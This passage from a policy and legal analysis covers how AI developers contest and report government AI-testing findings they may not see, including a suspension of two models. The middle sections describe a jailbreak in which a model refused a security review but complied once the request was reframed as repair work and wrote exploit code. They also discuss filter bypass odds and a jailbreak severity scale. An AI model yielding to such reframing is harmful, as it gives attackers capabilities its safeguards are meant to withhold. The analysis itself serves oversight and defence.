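If the agency wrote the summary for uncleared people, the words she heard are unclassified, so she has no classification to challenge. If an official mistakenly told her something classified, she still isn't an authorised holder. If Hickok is right that uncleared developers may not learn their own results, some won't even hear a summary.

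Her practical options are:

- **Find a holder who agrees with her.** An official at CAISI who has lawfully read an NSA report can challenge its classification, because section 1.8 covers holders in other agencies.
- **Ask for a declassification review.** For this she needs enough detail to identify the report, so during the call she should ask for its date, the office that wrote it and an unclassified title.
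- **Complain to ISOO**, which can consider complaints from people outside the government. According to The IT Law Wiki, its director can order an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the rules.
- **Get someone cleared.** This takes the longest, but it also gives the company a person who can judge the finding itself.

She could also ask for a written version of what she heard. An agency willing to say it to an uncleared person should find it fairly easy to put in writing.

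### Nuclear data, controlled unclassified information and private contracts

The executive order does not control Restricted Data, the legal term for most kinds of sensitive nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act defines it as all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of material such as enriched uranium and plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. The term covers much less than restricted information in general.

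An authorised holder can challenge the classification of Restricted Data, but the Energy Department makes the final decision and the appeals panel cannot overrule it. Anthropic could ask the NNSA, which is part of the department, to make one of the nuclear filter's indicators more specific. If the NNSA refused because the detail was Restricted Data, the department would also decide any appeal.

Developers can challenge a controlled unclassified information (CUI) designation more easily than a classification, since they don't need a clearance to hold CUI. Under 32 CFR 2002.50, a holder who thinks an agency has wrongly designated something as CUI can notify the agency, anonymously if necessary. The agency must acknowledge the challenge, give a timetable for its response and let the holder explain her reasons. She must keep protecting the information until the challenge is resolved. She can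 also ask the agency to end the controls early, although she would still need permission to publish.

If a private testing company supplied the information, none of these procedures applies. The developer has only its contractual rights and its influence as a customer. A private tester can usually agree to a new use within days because it doesn't have to consult other agencies, but it can also refuse for purely commercial reasons. If the tester has miscounted, showing it the error privately will probably work better than threatening to sue, since its business depends on customers trusting its scores.

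### How the UK compares

The British government has a less formal process for challenging markings. A recipient who thinks a document's marking is too high asks the originator to reconsider, and there is no equivalent of section 1.8's 60-day deadline or specialist appeals panel.

British freedom of information law gives developers a limited way to seek the release of documents. Anyone can request a document from the UK AI Security Institute, because it belongs to a government department covered by the Freedom of Information Act 2000. They should normally get a reply within 20 working days. Officials cannot refuse a request solely because of a document's classification marking. For most national security material, they must weigh the public interest in releasing it against the public interest in keeping it secret. A requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal,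 both outside the department.

However, the Act does not apply to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and information it has supplied to the institute is exempt from release regardless of the public interest. A developer may have a better chance of getting a finding released in Britain if the institute reached it by itself, and a worse chance if it came from an intelligence agency.

### Publishing a classified finding that the developer reproduces itself

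Suppose an agency classifies the finding that a model can break into a certain type of industrial controller. The developer then discovers the same thing using its own model, its own test equipment and public manuals. The developer may ordinarily publish its result, even though it matches the classified finding, because Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it.

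A federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion about the Espionage Act in *United States v. Heine* (1945). It threw out the espionage conviction of a man who had compiled reports on American aviation for a German car company, because he had used material that the government had not kept secret. The case is reassuring, but it is old and wouldn't protect someone who had started from a classified briefing.

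The developer therefore has to show that its result was independent. If a cleared engineer reads the finding and suggests that her colleagues "have a look at industrial controllers", their work is no longer independent, even if they never learn why she suggested it. The people who choose the topic, run the test and write the paper should not have read the finding or taken advice from anyone who has. They should keep dated records of who proposed the topic and which sources they used. The best evidence is a test plan that the developer finalized before the briefing.

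Several provisions could still cause trouble:

- If a government contract paid for the work, the agency may be able to argue that the developer produced the result for the government.
- A contractor or grantee that produces information it believes should be classified must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which then has 30 days to decide.
- Officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if putting them together reveals something new that meets the usual conditions. This is a bigger risk if some of the facts came from the government.
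- The testing agreement may restrict publication, whatever the classification rules allow. Export controls may matter too.

Publishing the result does not declassify the agency's report. Under section 1.1(c) of the order, even a leak of identical information does not automatically declassify it. A cleared employee who knows about both the result and the report still can't tell a journalist that they match.

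The developer can also confirm a secret by accident. Outsiders may know that a secret test happened, because some companies say so. For example, CBS News reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that the company submitted its Astra model for government review. If a developer that had always published scores for 12 hacking skills left one out just after such a review, readers could guess which skill worried the government.

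A fixed publication policy avoids this. The company decides in advance which skills it will report and in how much detail, then follows that policy whatever an agency tells it. If the agency asks for an exception, the two sides can discuss whether leaving out a score would reveal more than publishing it. The paper should not mention the government's finding at all, even to say that the results are "consistent" with it. It can also leave out working attack instructions, which could cause harm whether or not anyone has classified them.

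Nuclear information is the exception because the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data doesn't require the government to own or control the information. A private person could in principle create Restricted Data from public sources, and people often call such information "born secret". This is awkward for AI developers because a model trained only on public physics papers might combine them into a weapon design detail that counts as Restricted Data, even though nobody at the company has seen a secret document.

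In the best-known case, from 1979, a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, said he had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article. Higher courts never decided whether the government can constitutionally stop someone from publishing work like Morland's.

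A developer that gets a detailed answer about weapon design from its own model should restrict access to the answer and ask the Energy Department before publishing it. The developer might not learn whether the answer was correct. The department tells people with access to nuclear secrets not to comment on the accuracy of such material, because if they denied one claim, their silence about the next would look like confirmation.

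### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The most relevant current attempt to get AI testing records released comes from a non-profit rather than a developer. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that Allen's organisation, Protect Democracy, filed on 1 September 2026 over the unpublished framework for testing AI models under Executive Order 14409. The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Commerce and Treasury Departments. The case is in federal court in Washington, D.C., according to *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026).

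According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, which was supposed to set out confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Those three developers therefore already know part of what Protect Democracy wants to find out, while companies that were not consulted may have to decide whether to take part without having seen the requirements.

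When it filed its complaint, Protect Democracy also asked for a preliminary injunction, an early court order. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported that the group wanted the unclassified records by 30 September. Instead, the two sides reached an agreement that month. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms for companies joining a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

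On 30 October, the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal despite the September agreement. The government did provide an index that briefly describes each record:

| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
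| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security; a cybersecurity information-sharing law; internal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Internal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a model early | 46 pages | National security; the same law; confidential business information |

The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

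The draft order may be less revealing than it sounds. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House shelved a nearly identical order in late May and signed the final one on 2 June. If the withheld draft is that one, most of its wording is already public. The secret part would mainly be government lawyers' discussion of what the president had the power to do.

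The national security claim over the framework is harder to assess. To withhold a record on this ground, the government must show that it is "in fact properly classified", according to the statute quoted in Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*. A judge can review this, but judges usually defer to agencies about the likely damage. In its letter, the government warns of "grave damage". The executive order uses "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret, so the phrase does not show which level officials chose.

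It is also unclear when officials classified the framework. According to TechRadar, a White House spokesperson told reporters that the government would not necessarily share material with everyone just because it was unclassified. The remark may not have referred to the framework. If it did, officials could still have classified the framework after Protect Democracy requested it on 7 August. Section 1.7(d) of the order allows classification after a request, but only document by document and with a senior official taking part in or directing the decision.

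Hickok warned in June that the public could not use freedom of information requests to learn about the classified benchmark or its results. The lawsuit shows that people can at least make a request and force the government to list what it is withholding. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims by 6 November 2026.

If Protect Democracy wins its case, developers could learn what rules they would be accepting, but its narrowed request does not cover any model's test results. The case might even delay a company that wants to act sooner because, while it is pending, an agency need not process an authorised holder's challenge to the classification of the same framework.

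## Answering a government decision that rests on withheld evidence

A government can act on a secret finding in an afternoon, while getting that finding corrected or released can take months. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had to switch off both models and then work out what the government thought it had found.

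### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that used it for cyber defence in Project Glasswing.

Amazon researchers soon reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about it, according to Fortune (2026). Two people familiar with Amazon told Fortune that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

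Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm the next day, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

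On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but did not mention Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The disputed phone calls

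David Sacks, the former White House adviser, gave the administration's side in a post on X. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

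| Disputed point | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | An official told Axios that officials spent hours early on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model | A source at Anthropic told Axios that a 1 pm call gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat |
| The response | Sacks wrote that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | A source told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything |
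| The danger | Officials told Fox Business that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model | Anthropic wrote that it had seen only minor findings that other public models could match |

The accounts of the response may be partly compatible. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Amodei could have resisted those requests and still been willing to fix the flaw. But most of these claims come from unnamed people describing phone calls, so outsiders can't determine who is right.

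Amazon's public statement confirmed very little. A spokesperson told Fox Business that governments often ask the company for advice about security risks, and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to GeekWire, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem, although it also sells its own AI models.

### How Anthropic tested the claim

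By Anthropic's account, the government had given it only verbal evidence by the evening of 12 June, so the company reviewed the Amazon report, which it believed was the basis for the order. It could have been wrong about that, since officials told Fox Business that five other companies had also found the workaround, and the government could have had intelligence that it didn't mention. But Anthropic still named the report as the trigger in a later account, written after two weeks of talks with officials, so its guess looks correct.

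Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security. She describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems, but did the job when they presented it as ordinary repair work. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

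Anthropic then tested other models and reported that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic named could produce the same demonstration. Five were Anthropic's own: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. The others were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese rival.

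This is good evidence that the outputs in the report were not unusual. It would be stronger if Anthropic had published how many attempts each model needed and how much help it received. Finding a flaw is easier for a model if someone has pointed it to the right line of code.

The eight-model comparison also has a limitation that more attempts would not fix. If even Haiku 4.5, a small model, can complete a task, the task is too easy to show what a much stronger model can do. The researchers might have been able to use the same technique on harder code and get results that no other public model could produce.

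A developer could test this with harder flaws. In a hypothetical example, it collects 40 flaws that are not in any model's training data. Mythos 5 finds 30 of them and the best rival public model finds 8. If Fable 5 finds 9 with the jailbreak, the jailbreak adds almost nothing to what attackers already have. If it finds 28, the jailbreak unlocks nearly everything the safeguards are meant to withhold. Anthropic stated that the reported technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but did not describe a test like this one.

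### Whether the safeguard failed, and whether that helped attackers

Fable 5 refused the researchers' request, then did what they had asked after they reworded it. In that narrow sense, they got around the safeguard, but Moussouris wrote that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model that can repair code. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* quotes her as saying that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails". The two remarks are easier to reconcile if she meant that the researchers tried to get around the safeguard but obtained only help that a defender should be able to get.

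Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case. It had set its filters to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak only got past the filters for these probably harmless requests.

The exploit demonstration fits that account less well. In a later description of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic classes finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk. It classes exploit development as high-risk and expects the filters to block it. Writing code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw is arguably exploit development, even if eight other models can do it. The safeguard may therefore have failed to block something it was meant to block, even if attackers gained nothing new.

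Outside experts mostly addressed the second issue. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, dozens of them argued in an open letter that models like Mythos were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report. Their letter is therefore evidence about what AI models can generally do, but provides little evidence about what the Amazon researchers got from this model.

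According to CyberScoop, administration officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. That argument doesn't depend on how dangerous those outputs were. The worry is partly that the next jailbreak might be much worse, and running old findings on eight other models doesn't address that risk. Anthropic's better evidence is that testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

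### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the dispute was harder to resolve because developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same thing | The jailbreak significantly speeds up experts |
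| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but they cannot lower it.

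If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A model that found it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have given attackers a large advantage, but finding it today gives them none because every security scanner already detects it.

Based on Anthropic's own findings, the Amazon jailbreak would probably be CJS-0. That result is convenient for Anthropic, which proposed the scale, and it depends heavily on which existing tools count. An agency might reasonably score the same jailbreak higher if it knows from secret intelligence that a particular group of attackers can't get good results from current models.

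The scale could still help a developer that isn't allowed to see the evidence, because an agency could share the four scores without describing the technique. If the agency scored capability gain at 3 and breadth at 0, the developer would know that the agency was worried about one serious flaw, and could ask what the agency had used for comparison.

### What Anthropic's first statement missed

Anthropic published its first statement within hours of receiving the letter, describing a demonstration that had found a few minor, previously known flaws. It did not disclose until 30 June that Fable 5 had also written exploit code. This was probably the most important missing fact for a reader deciding whether the government had overreacted.

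Anthropic has not explained the omission. It may not have noticed the exploit code by that evening, or may have considered it too minor to mention. The first statement also named only GPT-5.5 as an example of a model with the same abilities, while the later one included the results from all eight.

The extra evidence did not change the main conclusion, but Anthropic could not have been sure of that on 12 June. A developer in this position should state which documents it has read, which findings it has reproduced and what it has not yet checked. Anthropic could have written, for example, "We have reproduced the vulnerability findings on one other model and are still checking the rest of the report." This would have been less reassuring, but Anthropic would not have had to add an awkward fact two weeks later.

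### The new filter and CAISI's test

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique described in the Amazon report over 99% of the time. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* later gave the figure as 99.9%. The figure doesn't measure how well the filter would stop other techniques.

Even for that technique, the number is less conclusive than it sounds. If the filter missed exactly 1% of attempts and each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would get through is:

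1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = about 63%

Other monitoring might catch somebody who tried 100 times. Anthropic also wrote that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how many. Anthropic tells users when a request is flagged and passes it to Opus 4.8, so they get an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

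Opus 4.8 is one of the eight models that could produce the exploit demonstration, so under this arrangement an attacker may still get much the same output from it unless its own safeguards stop the request. The filter makes more sense as protection against harder uses of the same technique, which Fable 5 might manage but Opus 4.8 can't.

Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports, citing Anthropic, that CAISI itself described the safeguards as "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published a statement about the test, which is unsurprising because officials had told it that month to stop publishing its assessments. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic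 "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which confirms that some kind of review took place but not that CAISI found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

If Anthropic has described CAISI's view accurately, that view applies to the old safeguards too, so the government's own testers would have thought highly of the safeguards that the Amazon researchers got around. That weakens the case for the suspension, but it is also a reminder that very good safeguards can have gaps.

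### How the export-control letter worked

Lutnick used what exporters call an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department normally changes its export rules in public, but such a letter lets it privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly sent these letters to sellers of computer chips, usually about specific customers in China, but no earlier letter had covered every foreign national.

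The letter relied on two legal grounds. One was a rule against exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other was a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered this a plausible legal framework but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's computers. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had said in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law didn't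 cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the government might defend its position by citing the risk that foreign companies would copy the models through distillation. But the essay argues that this is unconvincing because, under the export rules, giving a finished program of ordinary software to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

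### What an American court could review

An American court would probably focus more on the meaning of "export" than on Anthropic's tests. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge overturn a decision as arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from that review.

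A company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution. It may also be able to argue that officials clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave them. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court was willing to hear such an argument even though an earlier export law barred most review. But claims that officials exceeded their powers rarely succeed, and the Supreme Court compared them to a "Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

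Anthropic's strongest factual argument was that eight other models could do the same thing. In an ordinary case, this might have persuaded a judge that the decision was arbitrary, but under the export law a judge might never consider it.

The first lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026) and Mayer Brown. It argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal authority. The court may never have to decide the case, because the government lifted the controls a week later.

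### Ralls v. CFIUS and unclassified evidence

A developer that can't get a judge to reconsider the decision may still be able to demand some of the evidence. In the leading case, Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training site in 2012. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them.

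In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. The company was entitled to know about the official action, see the unclassified evidence behind it and have a chance to rebut that evidence. The court did not require the government to share anything classified.

In the Fable 5 case, this right would probably have given Anthropic the Amazon report, so Anthropic would not have had to guess which document to answer. The report presumably wasn't classified, since a private company wrote it and Anthropic was able to show it to an outside expert. If the government also had secret intelligence, Anthropic would have learned at most that it existed.

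The government could argue that *Ralls* doesn't apply. Ralls owned the wind farm projects outright, whereas American courts have long held that nobody has a guaranteed right to trade with foreigners. Anthropic could reply that the order had also shut down its business with Americans. The government would then say that Anthropic had chosen to stop serving Americans because it couldn't tell its American customers from its foreign ones.

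The right is also slow to enforce. Ralls waited almost 22 months for its ruling, then settled with the government without any court deciding whether its wind farms were dangerous. For most AI models, a ruling after 22 months would be useful only as a precedent.

### Special advocates in Britain

British courts can go further than *Ralls*, because a special advocate representing the company's interests may read the secret evidence. If a developer asked the High Court to review a government decision, the government could ask the court to hear part of the case in a closed hearing under the Justice and Security Act 2013. The developer and its own lawyers would have to leave, but the special advocate would stay.

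In the Fable 5 case, a special advocate could have asked whether the government had tried the same prompts on GPT-5.5, or whether it had any evidence besides the Amazon report. But once she had read the secret material, she could not have discussed it with Anthropic's engineers without the court's permission. Special advocates have long complained that they struggle to call expert witnesses, which would be a serious handicap in a dispute about how a model behaves. Before she reads anything secret, the developer should therefore give her its test results, a list of technical questions and an explanation of what each possible answer would mean.

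It is uncertain how much the developer itself would learn. In 2009, Britain's highest court ruled that people whose movements the government had restricted on suspicion of terrorism must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their special advocates. In *Tariq v. Home Office* (2011), it refused to extend this requirement to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. A company that has lost sales is arguably in a position more like the officer's.

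A British court might also have been more open to the argument that other models could do the same. In 2009, the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court quashed the order in 2013, partly because the Treasury had singled out one bank for a problem that other banks shared. The court also held a closed hearing to read a secret judgment in the case, and found nothing in it that affected the result.

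The Bank Mellat argument would suit a developer in Anthropic's position quite well. The open letter pointed out that the Commerce Department had not restricted OpenAI's Daybreak, which it said had similar abilities. The government would reply that Fable 5 differed because somebody had shown that its safeguards didn't work.

### Kadi II and the factual basis

The European Union's top court has given judges the most direct role in checking secret allegations. In 2001, the EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, after a United Nations committee listed him as an associate of Osama bin Laden. He received only a short summary of the reasons.

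In *Kadi II* (2013), the court ruled that the authorities must show that at least one reason sufficient to support their decision has a solid basis in fact. The person affected doesn't have to prove that the allegations are false. If the authorities have good security grounds for keeping evidence from him, the judges can read it themselves and consider whether a summary would be enough. They can also give the evidence less weight because he had no opportunity to answer it. If the authorities won't show it to the judges, the court must decide without it.

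Kadi won because the authorities had not supported any of their reasons with evidence. By the same standard, a government that had restricted Fable 5 would have had to state its reasons and give a judge the facts behind them. It could easily have used the Amazon report to show that a jailbreak existed, but to show that the jailbreak gave attackers a dangerous new ability, it would have needed evidence that answered Anthropic's comparison of eight models.

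European judges would probably still defer to the government on how much risk is acceptable. *Kadi II* also came nearly 12 years after the EU froze Kadi's assets, and nine months after the United Nations took him off its sanctions list.

### The right to be heard under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lets developers respond to the evidence before they lose access to the market. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in an earlier product safety law, so the Commission must state the exact grounds for its decision and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts.

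If a developer had received such a notice on 12 June, it would have had until at least 26 June to respond, and its model would have stayed on sale in the meantime. In an emergency the Commission may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. A reported cyberweapon might well count as an emergency, so Anthropic might have lost access just as quickly, but with a definite right to a review.

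The right to see the file comes mainly from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which allows exceptions for legitimate confidentiality and business secrets. A developer might therefore receive the findings with another company's name and methods blacked out. Anthropic could have run its comparison with such a file, as long as it still contained the prompts and the code.

The AI Act leaves national security to the member states, so these rights wouldn't apply if a single country restricted a model on security grounds. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there has been little time to see how much of a file it will share.

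### What to do, in order

1. Comply with the order as written, even while disputing it. Breaking American export rules deliberately can lead to 20 years in prison. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka pointed out that Anthropic could have kept more customers online if it had collected their nationality. Collecting it from everybody would be a large sacrifice of privacy for a rare event, but a developer could offer business customers a separate service for users whose status they have verified. It should also know which engineers could still work on a repair if an order covered foreign staff.

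2. Preserve the evidence the same day. The developer should keep exact copies of the model and its filters, since it may change both within days. Anthropic kept Fable 5's customer data for 30 days, so unless it stopped the deletions, records from launch day could have begun to disappear on 9 July. Someone should also write down the time and content of every call and email officials a summary to confirm. With such a record, it would have been much easier to establish whether Amodei refused to fix the flaw. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers to record when they lost access and which model they used instead.

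3. Ask for the basis in writing. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) is a letter in which four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the facts behind the order, the criteria for lifting it and the name of whoever would decide. A developer should ask all three. The last is easy to overlook, but Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) lists the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the NSA among the participants in technical talks that the Commerce Department led. If officials won't share a document, they may at least confirm whether the developer has the right one.

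4. Reproduce the finding. The developer should run the reported prompts on the preserved version first, then on other public models, and then on harder targets. It should report the failures too, including any case in which its own model does something that the others can't.

5. Seek an independent test. CAISI was a good choice because officials already trusted it, but the developer should ask in advance for a sentence that CAISI will let it quote. An outside expert can be quicker. Willison (2026) quotes The Atlantic's report that Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her. Even so, Anthropic chose her, and she soon campaigned publicly against the order, so officials may have seen her as an advocate. It would be better to agree on an expert with the government, and to get permission from the report's owner before sharing it.

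6. Offer a narrower remedy, ideally during the first call. A developer asked to withdraw a whole model within 90 minutes could offer to send all cybersecurity questions to an older model while both sides study the report. Officials may accept less than a full withdrawal, as they did on 26 June. The developer should also keep its promises specific. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, Lutnick's letter of 30 June named three commitments by Anthropic, including one to work with the government on standards for future releases. That goes well beyond fixing one jailbreak.

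7. Appeal before the deadline, even if talks are going well. Under the export rules, a company can generally ask a senior Commerce official to reconsider an action against it within 45 days, which for a letter dated 12 June would have been 27 July. An appeal doesn't suspend the order unless that official agrees, so the developer may also need to apply for a licence or go to court. It needs a formal decision to challenge, however. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. A developer that agrees to such a request should get it in writing, with an end date, because it will probably have no order to appeal.

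## Telling others about conclusions that rest on restricted information

A developer that has acted on a secret finding usually has to explain its decision to people who are not allowed to read the finding. Directors ask why the company delayed a release, customers ask whether the product is safe, and journalists want a statement they can quote. A statement such as "government testing found no serious risk" makes all of them more confident than the developer's evidence justifies.

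### A short form for reporting a conclusion

The following form is a proposal, not a published standard. It has six entries:

1. Who tested which version of the model, with which safeguards, on what kind of task and when.
2. What the originator showed the developer, such as a full report, a summary or a phone call.
3. What the developer reproduced in its own tests.
4. What the developer takes on trust.
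5. What the developer may not say.
6. What would change the developer's view.

The most important distinction is between what the developer reproduced and what it takes on trust. A developer that has only read about a jailbreak knows that somebody reported it, but has to run it to find out whether it works. If the developer also tells readers in advance which news would matter to its conclusion, it will be harder for it to explain away bad news later.

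The finished text probably restates restricted information, so the originator has to approve it before it leaves the compartment. The entry on what the developer may not say can also reveal information if it appears only in bad years, so including the same sentence in every report is safer: "We may hold government findings that we cannot describe."

### Rewriting "government testing found no serious risk"

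Suppose an agency gives a developer a one-page summary, which reports that its model scored below the agency's limit on a set of hacking tasks. The developer's press office turns this into "government testing found no serious risk". In the form above, the same conclusion might read:

> Between 5 and 16 October, a US agency tested the 1 October version of our model, with its misuse filter off, on 20 hacking tasks. It told us the model scored below the agency's limit. We saw a one-page summary, but not the tasks, the score or the limit. We wrote 60 similar tasks, and the model completed 26. We are relying on the agency's grading and its view of what is dangerous. We may not name the agency or describe its tasks. We will review our conclusion before we release a stronger version, or sooner if the agency corrects its result or the model completes more than 35 of our tasks with better tools.

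The press office's sentence seems to cover every kind of risk, but the agency tested only hacking and didn't use the words "no serious risk". The sentence also leaves out that the model completed nearly half of the developer's own tasks, which some readers would consider serious, and that it scored below the limit even without its filter, which is reassuring.

If there is room for only one sentence, the developer could write: "A US agency told us that our model scored below its limit on one set of hacking tasks, but we have not seen the tasks, the score or the limit."

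Real statements can be much vaguer. In September 2026, Sam Altman called the government's review of OpenAI's Astra model "productive", according to CBS News. Readers learn from this how the review went, but not what the reviewers found.

### Boards, users, regulators and the public

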